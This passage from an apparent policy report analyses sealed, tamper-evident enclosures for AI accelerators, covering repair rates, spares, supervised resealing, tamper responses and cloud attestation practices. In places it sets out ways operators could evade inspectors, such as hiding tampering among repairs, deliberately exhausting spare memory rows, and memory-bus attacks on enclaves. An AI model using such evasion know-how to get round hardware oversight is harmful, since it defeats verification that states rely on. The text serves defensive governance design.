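The other figure comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 855 days of its error logs. Six of 848 GPUs had memory errors that the hardware couldn't correct, and the operators probably replaced those GPUs. That is a rate of about 0.3% a year. This rate leaves out every other kind of fault, so the full repair rate is almost certainly higher.

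### How long a sealed unit lasts

Suppose each accelerator develops faults that need a technician at an annual rate *r*, and that faults are independent. The chance that *n* accelerators all last *t* years without one is

exp(−*rnt*)

The table uses three rates: Delta's 0.3%; 3%, the low end of IBM's range under the assumption above; and 9%, the rate at which faulty GPUs and memory interrupted the Llama 3 run. Using the 9% rate means assuming that every such interruption needed a technician.

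| | *r* = 0.3% | *r* = 3% | *r* = 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator lasts a year | 99.7% | 97% | 91% |
| A tray of four lasts a year | 99% | 89% | 70% |
| A rack of 72 lasts a year | 81% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Expected faults in the rack per year | 0.2 | 2.2 | 6.5 |

A tray may well go a year without a repair, but a sealed rack needs a way to handle faults at any of these rates. Even at 0.3%, about one rack in five would have a fault within a year, and 58% would within four years.

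These calculations leave out the other parts in the enclosure. In Meta's newer job, devices on the servers' internal expansion links caused 18% of interruptions and solid-state drives caused 4.4%. Moving the drives outside the enclosure would remove one reason to open it, if the accelerators encrypt the data they write to them.

But faults aren't spread evenly. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. If a few bad units cause most of the faults, more of the remaining enclosures will last the year than the formula predicts.

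### Spare accelerators inside the enclosure

Tolerating partial failure, which Petrie and Aarne list as the alternative to regular maintenance, means sealing in more accelerators than the owner needs.

An accelerator fails within a year with probability *p* = 1 − exp(−*r*). If the enclosure has *n* accelerators and *s* of them are spares, the chance that it still has enough working ones at the end of the year is the binomial sum

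Σ C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 0 to *s*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* accelerators fail. At 9% a year, a rack of 72 with 8 spares has an 84% chance of lasting the year. It needs 12 spares, a sixth of the rack, to reach 99%. At 3% it needs six, and at 0.3% it needs two. If nobody could open the rack for four years, the 9% rate would require about 31 spares.

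Operators usually keep fewer spares. Lablup had 3 spare servers alongside 60 in use, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run with 4 alongside 60. Microsoft kept 3.37% of its accelerators in reserve. ByteDance estimates how many machines are likely to fail at once and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases. These operators can keep small reserves because they replenish them, while a sealed rack has to start with all the spares it will ever use.

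A rack therefore needs far fewer spares if its owner can restock them often. At the 9% failure rate, one spare accelerator would cover a rack's failures in more than 99% of weeks, so an owner who could restock every week would need 1 spare instead of 12.

### Whether a spare can take over

A spare accelerator is useful only if it can connect to the others at full speed. In an NVL72, the fastest links run only within the rack, so a spare in the next rack can't simply take a failed accelerator's place. Google Cloud's *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* points out that operators of these systems may have to manage groups of connected trays together, not just individual machines.

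Google's own accelerators use a more flexible layout. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of 9,216 chips in groups of 64, called cubes. Each cube fills a rack, and switches with tiny movable mirrors redirect the light that carries data between racks. An operator can therefore connect any working cubes into one machine. Four large jobs can use 128 of the 144 cubes, which leaves 16 as spares for any of them. Jouppi and colleagues say that without these switches, each rack would probably need its own spares and extra switching equipment, which could take up nearly half its space.

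This layout suits sealed racks because the operator can replace a faulty rack without moving or opening anything, but it doesn't remove the need for repairs. If one failed chip put its whole cube out of use and nobody could open the cubes, the system would drop below 128 working cubes after about eight days at a chip failure rate of 9% a year, or after about eight months at 0.3%. The cubes would last longer if they could keep working with a failed chip, or if each had a few spare chips inside.

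### Replacing the whole sealed unit

The owner could also remove a faulty unit, send it away still sealed and install another. Nobody would then have to open the enclosure at the data center. This works best with small units. Nobody normally repairs the inside of a chip package, so sealing the package wastes nothing when the chip fails. Scrapping a tray of four accelerators because one failed would waste three working ones. The owner would have to replace about 1.2% of these trays each year at an annual accelerator failure rate of 0.3%, 11% at 3%, and 30% at 9%.

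Sending the trays to a trusted repair center would recover most of that value, but the center would become an attractive target because someone there could alter many trays before resealing them. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) also found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so it may be better to retire a unit after a second fault than to open it again.

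### Supervised opening and resealing

For a rack or a large server, scrapping the unit is too expensive, so someone has to open it. A supervised repair could work like this:

1. The operator takes the unit out of service, and the unit erases its secrets.
2. An inspector examines the seal and enclosure before the technician starts, because the repair could destroy evidence of earlier tampering.
3. The technician replaces the failed part while the inspector watches. They record the identities of the old and new parts.
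4. The inspector takes custody of the old part.
5. After testing, the inspector applies a new seal or records a new fingerprint of the enclosure. The unit then receives new keys.

This would work with a sealed case or anti-tamper radio, but not with a potted mesh.

An owner with 100,000 accelerators would need about 300 repairs a year at the 0.3% rate, or 9,000 a year (roughly 25 a day) at the 9% rate. The IAEA checks fewer than three times that many seals worldwide in a year. Making 9,000 repairs a year would require inspectors who live near the site, but that may be feasible for a data center worth billions of dollars.

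Inspectors don't have to come immediately. If they visit once a week, a faulty tray waits three and a half days on average. Even at the 9% rate, only about 0.35% of trays would be out of use at any time. Repairs of the new accelerators described in *SIGMA* often took several days anyway. With sealed racks, weekly visits would leave much more hardware idle if each fault stopped all 72 accelerators, since about 6% of racks would be waiting at any time. The best arrangement for a rack is probably a few spares inside and a regular schedule of supervised repairs.

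### Repairs as cover for tampering

Every repair gives the owner a legitimate reason to break a seal, bring in new parts and take old ones away. A technician could add a connection while replacing a memory card, or swap a working accelerator for a broken one and remove the working one as scrap. A dead chip can't produce a cryptographic signature to prove its identity, so the inspector has to rely on physical marks, which the owner may be able to forge.

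A high repair rate also makes extra openings harder to notice. If an owner expects 300 genuine repairs a year, the actual total will usually fall within about 35 of that, so 100 additional openings would stand out. With 9,000 expected repairs, the normal range is about 190 either way, so 100 more could easily go unnoticed. In practice, inspectors' uncertainty about the true repair rate would be a bigger problem than random variation. They could reduce that uncertainty by comparing similar fleets and requiring diagnostic records for each fault.

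An authentic error record doesn't prove that a fault was accidental. Nvidia GPUs contain spare rows of memory that replace faulty ones, and a GPU qualifies for a warranty return when it has used up the spares in one section. *GPUThor* (2026) reports that a GPU's owner can use up these spares on purpose, and that two of the four GPUs tested reached the warranty threshold. These GPUs lacked some of the protections in data-center models, so the result may not apply to the newest accelerators.

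Warranty returns create another gap, because the manufacturer needs to open a failed unit to diagnose it, while inspectors may want to keep or destroy it. The inspector could send the unit directly to the manufacturer, which would confirm that it received the registered part. The warranty would also have to allow for an enclosure that another company fitted.

### Testing before sealing, and losses from false alarms

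The best time to find weak parts is before sealing the enclosure, and operators do this with *burn-in*, which means running new hardware under load until early failures show up. If 1% of new accelerators failed in their first month, a rack of 72 would have about an even chance of at least one failure in that month. Most of Delta's uncorrectable memory errors occurred during its testing phase. Google's newest chips have built-in tests that run during manufacture, burn-in and normal operation.

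Burn-in doesn't find every problem with a new design. On Microsoft's new accelerators, many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, and validating each server before use made large jobs run longer between failures. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the training-failure rate of Meta's AMD accelerators more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed problems that appeared only at scale. It would therefore be sensible to keep a new accelerator model in an easily reopened enclosure for its first few months, or to wait until the model is mature before sealing it in permanently. Someone also has to supervise the burn-in, or the owner could tamper with the hardware before the first seal goes on.

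False alarms add to these losses if the response to an alarm makes the accelerators inside the enclosure unusable. If each enclosure averaged one false alarm a century, the owner would lose an average of 1% of its accelerators a year, whether each enclosure held 4 or 72. That is more than three times the replacement rate for memory faults on Delta, and the accelerators lost to false alarms would still have been working.

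## Erase keys, disable the chip or report: choosing a response

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the enclosure responds. It can erase its keys, permanently disable the accelerator, or report the event to someone outside. Petrie and Aarne say the right choice depends on the threat.

### Erasing keys leaves a working processor

Once a governed accelerator has erased its keys, it can't sign claims about its work or read stored data encrypted under those keys. This is usually enough to stop someone from copying a model, provided the enclosure also clears the decrypted weights from the accelerator's memory. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and can move about 3 TB per second, so overwriting all of it would take about 27 milliseconds, much less time than a drill would need to reach it.

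Erasing keys leaves the processor working, so it doesn't stop an overt adversary. An owner who no longer cares about proving anything to outsiders can still load its own software and train a model.

### Reporting by falling silent

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, like the one described earlier for nuclear safeguards, and that overseers investigate any accelerator that fails to send one. If the accelerator signs these signals with its private key, erasing the key also stops the signals, which can alert the overseers.

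Networks also lose messages. If 100,000 accelerators each sent a signal every hour, overseers would expect 2.4 million signals a day. If one in a million were lost, they would have to investigate two or three accelerators a day. Waiting for two missed signals in a row would prevent nearly all of these false alarms if the losses were independent, and would add only an hour's delay.

Reporting preserves the machine, but someone has to act on the report. If the host state refuses to let inspectors in, the owner can keep using the accelerator.

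Makers of security modules already offer recoverable responses. Thales' *Tamper Events* explains that after an alarm, a Luna module stops working until a security officer clears the alarm, but by default it keeps its contents. Customers can choose to have them deleted instead. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* describes a module whose operator must reset it to factory settings and can then recover the keys from a backup. These arrangements suit owners protecting their own keys, but the owner of a governed accelerator is the suspected tamperer, so someone else would have to clear the alarm.

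### Three ways to disable an accelerator

Permanent disablement is the only one of the three responses that denies the hardware to an overt adversary. Petrie and Aarne describe three methods.

| Method | How it works | Retrofit? | Public evidence of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antifuses | A high voltage permanently connects thousands or millions of tiny links, leaving the chip in a state in which it can't run | No, the chipmaker has to design them in | Apparently no test on an accelerator |
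| Destructive voltage | Capacitors discharge into critical parts of the chip | Yes, by adding circuits around the chip | Apparently no test on an accelerator |
| Reactive material | A layer on the chip's surface produces intense heat | Yes, in principle | Laboratory demonstration on a smaller chip |

Petrie and Aarne consider antifuses highly effective. But Petrie notes that writing to them requires an external high-voltage source, which an attacker may be able to disable. Capacitors have a similar weakness because they have to be charged. Losing power can therefore prevent both methods from working, whereas it eventually erases a key in battery-backed memory.

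*Nanothermite based anti-tamping technology* (Sevely, Assié-Souleille and colleagues, 2023) describes an add-on module that destroys a chip with reactive material and needs no special chip design. In the demonstration, 400 mg of the material destroyed about 120 mm³ of silicon in under 10 milliseconds, but the paper's summary gives no failure rate. A recent Nvidia accelerator would be harder to destroy because its two large pieces of silicon have roughly ten times the volume and the cold plate would draw some of the heat away. The reactive layer would also impede cooling during normal operation.

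Some "self-destructing" chips destroy only a key. Seven Days reports that Eric Hunt-Schroeder of Marvell Technology and Tian Xia of the University of Vermont have spent several years developing one. Columbia University's *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* explains that the chip raises the voltage on the circuits that generate its key. The extra current pushes metal atoms out of place in narrow wires, which breaks the connections. This erases the key permanently but wouldn't necessarily stop the rest of a processor from working.

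A mechanism that disables chips has to be very reliable to be useful against a state. If it failed on 2% of 100,000 accelerators, the state would keep 2,000 working ones, about as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1% would take about 300 destructive tests with no failures. Those tests would measure only how the mechanism performs when nobody is trying to stop it.

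Petrie's embedded off-switch needs no destructive pulse, because the chip stops when its licenses run out. Cutting the power doesn't help an attacker, since a restarted chip needs a new license. Petrie chose this design because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown locations.

### Why withholding firmware is weaker

An enclosure PUF could make the accelerator unusable without destroying anything. The manufacturer would use the key derived from the enclosure to encrypt the firmware, or the tuned settings the accelerator needs to run, so an accelerator in a damaged enclosure couldn't start.

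Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner could unlock all its devices by obtaining the firmware just once, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Giving each device its own key doesn't solve this, because all the keys protect copies of the same file. Settings unique to each chip would be harder to steal in bulk, but an owner with the tuning procedure could presumably work them out again.

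Petrie and colleagues suggest a makeshift version for early systems, in which the device wipes the data it needs to boot. This probably has the same weakness if the owner has a copy of the data and can restore it. Changing the state of a chip's antifuses avoids this weakness, because a leaked file can't repair the chip.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose each accelerator has its own enclosure, and there is one false alarm per 1,000 devices a year. A fleet of 100,000 would have 100 false alarms a year. If each alarm permanently disables the accelerator, the owner loses 100 accelerators a year. The $5 billion data center in the earlier example costs an average of $50,000 per accelerator. At that price, the loss is $5 million a year, or 0.1% of the total cost. If the enclosures only erase keys or report, the owner has about two inspections a week, and the accelerators can return to service.

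A loss of 0.1% a year is probably tolerable, but many false alarms can happen at once. If excessive heat triggered permanent disablement, one cooling failure could destroy a rack of 72 accelerators worth $3.6 million, and a hall-wide failure could destroy all 100,000. IBM (2021) warns in the installation manual for its 4769 card that an accident can trigger the tamper sensors just as an attack can. That risk of permanent loss is acceptable for a small card but not for a whole data center.

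It can also be hard to tell afterward whether an alarm was false. Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes* lists a code for a serious tamper event whose cause the module couldn't determine. Destroying the accelerator might erase evidence of what happened.

### Requiring sensors to agree

Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't succeed by defeating just one. But each sensor can also cause a false alarm.

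Suppose an enclosure has three sensors, each of which misses 10% of attacks. In a fleet of 100,000 enclosures, each type of sensor causes 100 false alarms a year. Ten of these come from events, such as a hard knock, that set off all three sensors, and the other 90 are independent.

| What triggers the response | False alarms per year | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, with no others fitted | 100 | 10% |
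| Any one of three | 280 | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 10 | 2.8% |
| All three | 10 | 27% |

Requiring two of the three sensors to agree causes fewer false alarms and misses fewer attacks than relying on one sensor. Two independent false alarms will almost never happen within the same second, so nearly all the remaining false alarms come from causes that affect more than one sensor. Requiring all three to agree doesn't remove those shared causes, and it misses far more attacks.

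These figures assume that the sensors miss attacks independently. An attacker who knew the rule would try to disable two particular sensors, so the enclosure should count a sensor that stops responding as having detected tampering. Waiting for sensors to agree also gives the attacker more time.

A designer could let any one sensor make the enclosure erase its keys, but require two to disable the chip permanently. In this example, the owner would have 280 false alarms a year but lose only ten accelerators. The other 270 would need an inspection and new keys.

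### Sabotage, dead batteries and fire

A saboteur, unlike a thief, only has to set off the tamper sensors. If the response is permanent, an employee with a drill could destroy accelerators very quickly, and someone who could shut off the cooling might not need to enter the hall. If the response is recoverable, these attacks would cause only downtime and extra inspections.

The mechanism's designers could also be saboteurs. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could plant a backdoor that disables accelerators on a signal or at a set time. It could also introduce subtle errors that slow AI development, as the Stuxnet malware did to Iran's uranium enrichment. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that people could misuse enforcement mechanisms to disrupt legitimate AI work.

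License-based off-switches have another single point of failure in the authorizer's keys. Petrie points out that someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips. He recommends keeping backups in several places. To guard against network failures, he suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback.

Power loss is a difficult case because a monitor has to treat it as possible tampering, as IBM's cards do. A Luna module deletes its contents when its battery runs out, even if the customer has chosen the recoverable response for other alarms. If a dead battery triggered permanent disablement, an owner could lose accelerators stored in a warehouse. But if it only erased keys, an overt adversary could let the battery run down and then open the enclosure without disabling the accelerators.

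Reactive material is the main fire risk. Scaled up from Sevely and colleagues' demonstration, the charge for each accelerator might be about 4 grams, or roughly 400 kg for 100,000. A charge that went off by accident could heat neighboring accelerators and trigger their alarms. Batteries add a smaller risk. IBM warns that the lithium cells in its card can cause fires or chemical burns if crushed or heated above 100 °C. Antifuses don't produce this kind of heat, which is another reason to prefer them in new chips.

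### Fear of a foreign off-switch

Ansari rates remote disablement as technically plausible with more research but politically speculative, and he expects many states to reject it. One proposal would require several independent countries to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but he says nobody has designed such a system in detail.

Petrie and colleagues propose keeping tamper detection and response entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them over a network. This is a good solution for the enclosure, because an overt adversary who wanted to remove the hardware restrictions would have to open it anyway. The owner would still want to check a random sample of devices for a hidden trigger.

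An "all OK" signal needs a connection, but only an outgoing one. Petrie and Aarne suggest using *data diodes*, which pass data in only one direction, to deliver licenses to isolated chips without letting data out. A diode facing the other way could let the signal out without letting commands in.

Separating the tamper response doesn't remove every remote off-switch. If a chip needs regular licenses or updates, whoever issues them can stop the chip by withholding them. Ansari describes a scheme where a chip with an expired license falls back to 1% of its normal performance. Petrie and Aarne discuss guaranteeing the owner a minimum level of use that nobody can revoke. They acknowledge that a high minimum would weaken enforcement, while a very low one would be almost the same as an off-switch. If the permanent fallback software had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

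An accelerator set up only for verification avoids most of this problem. Petrie and colleagues argue that it would give states no coercive power they didn't already have.

### Matching the response to the purpose

| Purpose | What the intruder wants | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | To copy model weights or keys | Erase keys and decrypted data immediately, then report so that nobody trusts the device again |
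| Verification | To falsify records without getting caught | Erase the signing key and let the missing signal prompt an inspection |
| Enforcement | To keep using the accelerator without restrictions | Permanently disable it |

Early agreements will probably focus on verification, for which a permanent response adds a lot of risk and little benefit. However, states may later want enforcement, and nobody can add antifuses to existing chips. Overseers could still retrofit capacitors, but a state considering leaving the agreement would have little reason to let them. If states want to keep the option of enforcement, chipmakers would have to include antifuses years before anyone agrees to connect them to a tamper sensor.

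## How cloud operators protect confidential computing hardware today

Large cloud operators use tamper switches, locked racks and monitored halls, mostly to keep thieves and rogue employees away from customers' data. Confidential computing depends heavily on these protections because it splits responsibility between several parties. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. The customer gets an attestation but has to trust whoever runs the chip to keep people from interfering with the chip.

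### Apple's hardware checks

Apple has published the fullest account of such protections, for its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) service. PCC handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), the design allows for an attacker who can physically reach a server and knows how to defeat some of its hardware security. Each server goes through these steps:

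1. At the factory, Apple makes an inventory of the server's components and takes high-resolution images of them.
2. Apple seals the server and activates its tamper switch.
3. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process.
4. If the server passes, Apple issues a certificate for its cryptographic keys, which depend on a unique identifier inside its processor.
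5. A user's device checks the certificate and sends data only to servers that have a valid one.

The factory images could reveal tampering done before sealing, such as an extra component on a circuit board, but probably not an altered circuit inside a chip.

In an audit report, Apple (2026) says a server must pass five checks, and people from three separate Apple teams must take part, before it gets a certificate. Apple keeps the signing keys in offline hardware security modules. One signing session can cover thousands of servers, so software automates most of the work. The software also confirms that the modules haven't issued certificates outside these sessions.

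The auditors concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. But they did not examine physical security at the data centers where Apple rents space from Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year. Apple expects the companies to film the access points to its servers and keep the images for 90 days, so an inspector who came once a year would find footage from only the previous three months.

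The auditors also say that such controls are inherently limited against attackers with advanced technical means. Their report is meant for Apple, its business customers and certain security researchers, and under its terms no one else should rely on it.

### Making one server less useful to an attacker

Apple also limits what an attacker could gain from a tampered server. Another company relays each request to hide the user's internet address, and the routing information doesn't identify the user. The user's device encrypts the request so that only a small group of servers can read it. An attacker who controls a few servers therefore can't direct a particular person's requests to them.

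Suppose the service has 10,000 servers, an attacker has compromised ten, and 20 randomly chosen servers can read each request. The attacker could then read about 2% of requests. A user who sent 100 requests would have an 86% chance of having at least one read, but the attacker couldn't choose in advance whose requests to read.

This works because each server handles only a small share of users' data. It wouldn't protect the AI model, because every server or group of servers that runs the model holds a copy of the weights.

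### Apple's service in Google's buildings

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would run some PCC requests on Google's servers, which use Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple neither makes this hardware nor controls the buildings. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additional protections:

- A ledger lists all the Google hardware in the service. Anyone can add entries only at the end, and cryptography makes it possible to check that nobody has changed earlier ones.
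- For any component that could leak users' data, the attestation depends on at least two *roots of trust* from independent vendors. A root of trust is a component that the other security checks rely on.

The system combines Google's Titan security chip with Intel's and Nvidia's confidential computing features (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Someone who stole one vendor's key should still fail the other vendor's check. This is an improvement, but both roots of trust are in the same building, so an intruder with enough time could attack both. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

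### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

At its own data centers, Google uses biometric identification, metal detectors, cameras, vehicle barriers and lasers that detect intruders. It also keeps some servers in other companies' buildings.

Google plans for attacks by people who have permission to be in the data hall. In a document last updated in May 2024, Google describes disabling unneeded ports, putting some racks in locked enclosures and fitting sensors that detect when someone opens a server. If a rack door alarm and a server sensor go off together, software can stop sensitive services, wipe their data, disconnect the rack from the network and move the work elsewhere.

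This is a recoverable tamper response already designed for a large data center. Google claims that even an attacker who reaches a machine can't extract any data. That claim seems too strong, because Google gives no test results and an attacker might avoid triggering the sensors.

Google also says that if staff can't erase an old storage drive, they store it securely until they can destroy it. According to ServeTheHome, staff pass drives into the destruction room through a two-way locker, and people leaving the data center floor go through metal detectors. A governed data center would need similar controls for failed accelerators.

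Amazon and Microsoft have comparable physical security, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. That is much weaker evidence than an operator's own documents or an audit. The post is more detailed about what each company's attestations prove:

| Operator | Does the operator vouch for the machine? | Main limitation |
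|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, through a virtual security chip whose certificates lead back to Microsoft | Customers can't confirm that the Microsoft software underneath matches the published source code |
| Amazon (Nitro) | Yes, Amazon signs the whole attestation | No protection against an Amazon insider with physical access |
| Google (standard confidential machines) | No, although Google was reportedly working on it | The same attestation could come from a machine outside Google's buildings |

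Google does sign attestations for Confidential Space, a more restricted service that runs customers' software in a managed environment.

### What the chipmakers promise

Product descriptions can make attestation sound like proof that nobody has touched the hardware. Google Cloud tells customers they can verify they are using "authentic, untampered hardware". RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a company's claim that the technology is "tamper-proof against physical access".

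Microsoft makes a narrower claim, that its staff can't read or alter customers' data in memory by changing the *hypervisor*, the software that manages virtual machines. This claim could be true even if someone who opened the server could read the data.

A product's *threat model* defines which attacks it is supposed to withstand. Intel's and AMD's threat models exclude physical attacks on the memory bus, the wires between a processor and its memory. In 2025, researchers used cheap hardware on that bus to break both companies' latest server protections, including ones that Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on.

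In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said that such attacks remained out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD planned no mitigations for the same reason. The chipmakers had responded the same way to two earlier attacks, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers recommended software changes but expected them to be expensive.

Independent reviews can have the same gap, so a product can pass them without anyone having tested its physical security. A review of a preview of Confidential Space by NCC Group, a security consultancy, did not cover attacks with physical access to the processor. A later review by NCC Group (2025) left out Intel's underlying technology.

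Excluding physical attacks is reasonable if the customer trusts the operator. An outsider would have to get equipment past the guards, and an operator caught attacking its own customers could lose its business. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but considers it a significant extra layer of defense.

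Operators responded to the 2025 attacks by citing the physical security of their data centers. Phala, a smaller cloud company, told customers they were safe because its servers were in data centers with biometric access and video surveillance. It acknowledged that attestation alone doesn't prove where a machine is. Several blockchain networks that had relied on attestation either began restricting who could run their servers or already did, so in practice they were trusting particular operators as well as the hardware.

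### Linking an attestation to an operator

An ordinary attestation identifies the type of processor and the software it started with, but not its location. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, use the term *Proof of Cloud* for cryptographic evidence that a machine belongs to a known data center operator. Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsement, works like this:

1. The operator records the unique identifiers of the machines it buys.
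2. When staff install a machine, it generates a new identity that a factory reset would replace.
3. The operator signs a token stating that this identity is in its inventory.
4. The machine includes the identity in every attestation.
5. The customer checks that the identity matches the one in the operator's token.

Someone who forged an attestation with a stolen key would also need an identity that the operator had endorsed. If the operator suspected someone had stolen a machine's key, it could reset the machine, which would invalidate the old endorsement.

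A second method, Data Center Execution Assurance, compares measurements from the processor with measurements from a separate security chip that the infrastructure's owner vouches for. It also checks the hypervisor, which Intel's method doesn't. Time limits make it harder for an operator to pass a challenge to a machine elsewhere. Light travels about 200 km through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a machine 100 km away adds at least a millisecond to the round trip. A machine 1 km away adds only a hundredth of a millisecond, which would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary delays.

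Neither method continuously proves that a machine is in a particular building. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine and keep producing valid attestations until the token expired. A token that lasted 90 days would leave time for a training run as long as DeepSeek V3's. Shorter-lived tokens would help only if someone checked that the machine was still there before the operator renewed them.

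These methods are also at an early stage. When the Ritual engineer wrote, Intel had published its specification but hadn't released the tools, and AMD hadn't announced an equivalent. A separate alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, was using human witnesses to confirm that operators had particular machines. It had planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring but hadn't deployed either.

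### Aarne's proposal for checking a whole site

Aarne's 2025 proposal would add evidence from the building itself, because outsiders could check the chips' attestations against camera footage and entry records.

Suppose a server reports that someone opened it at 10:05. The door records should show a technician entering beforehand, and the camera should show that person at the right rack. When the server restarts, its attestation should identify the same components as before, except any the technician had permission to replace. If the camera shows someone opening the server but the server reports nothing, an inspector has a reason to visit.

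Google already combines door alarms with signals from its servers. The main change would be to let outsiders check the records and make them hard for the operator to alter.

Aarne thinks the system could have commercial benefits too, because AI companies could prove to customers and regulators that they were meeting security requirements at any given moment. It could also support international agreements, for example by letting a developer prove that a model had certain safeguards or reasoned in human-readable text, without revealing its weights.

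In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, Ruiloba Portilla (2025) reviewed existing standards to prepare for setting minimum requirements. He points out that existing rules and voluntary commitments rely heavily on AI companies' own reports. He also warns that sophisticated attacks could defeat cameras, so inspectors would have to check them on site.

### What outsiders can check now

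Outsiders can check much more about PCC's software than about its hardware. Apple promised to publish every production version of the software and list it in a public log that nobody can secretly alter. A user's device sends data only to servers whose attestations match a listed version. Researchers can examine the software and earn rewards for finding flaws.

Apple's hardware checks are thorough, but outsiders mostly see descriptions and audit conclusions instead of the underlying evidence. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach say Apple's process doesn't allow third-party verification.

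| Claim | What an outsider can check | What rests on the operator's word |
|---|---|---|
| The server runs approved software | Its attestation, and for PCC the published software | Nobody has physically extracted the keys or altered the hardware |
| The hardware was genuine on arrival | Certificates, and for PCC an auditor's conclusion | The images, inspections and test results behind them |
| The machine belongs to a known operator | The operator's signature, where there is one | The machine is still in the operator's building |
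| Only authorized people reach the servers | Published policies and some audit reports | The actual footage and entry records |

This is decent evidence for a customer deciding whether to send private data to a cloud service. The operator has a lot to lose from a scandal, and its security staff want to stop the same intruders the customer is worried about.

### When the operator is the suspect

Most of these practices provide much less assurance under an AI agreement, because the suspect may be the operator that employs the guards, controls the cameras and decides which machines to endorse.

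Apple, for example, requires three teams to take part in issuing certificates. This protects customers against one corrupt team, but would offer little protection if Apple's management ordered all three to approve a tampered server. The outside observer and auditor might object, but Apple presumably chooses and pays them, an arrangement that worked badly for PIN terminals.

Some practices that protect customers would make an inspector's work harder. PCC deletes users' data after each request, and its servers discard the keys to their stored data whenever they restart. Google can respond to an intruder by wiping data, and operators destroy old drives. An inspector trying to reconstruct what a data center computed last year might need that data. A governed data center would have to keep a protected log of its activity while deleting customers' private data.

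Many of the same procedures would be useful if people outside the company controlled them. Inspectors could keep their own copies of the factory images, and several states could have to approve a server before it receives a certificate. Cameras could send signed footage directly to the inspectors. If the hall is the security boundary, these measures would make it much harder for one company or government to hide tampering. But certificates issued on arrival can't show what happens to a server afterward, and someone who reached the memory bus without triggering an alarm could still make the server's attestations worthless.
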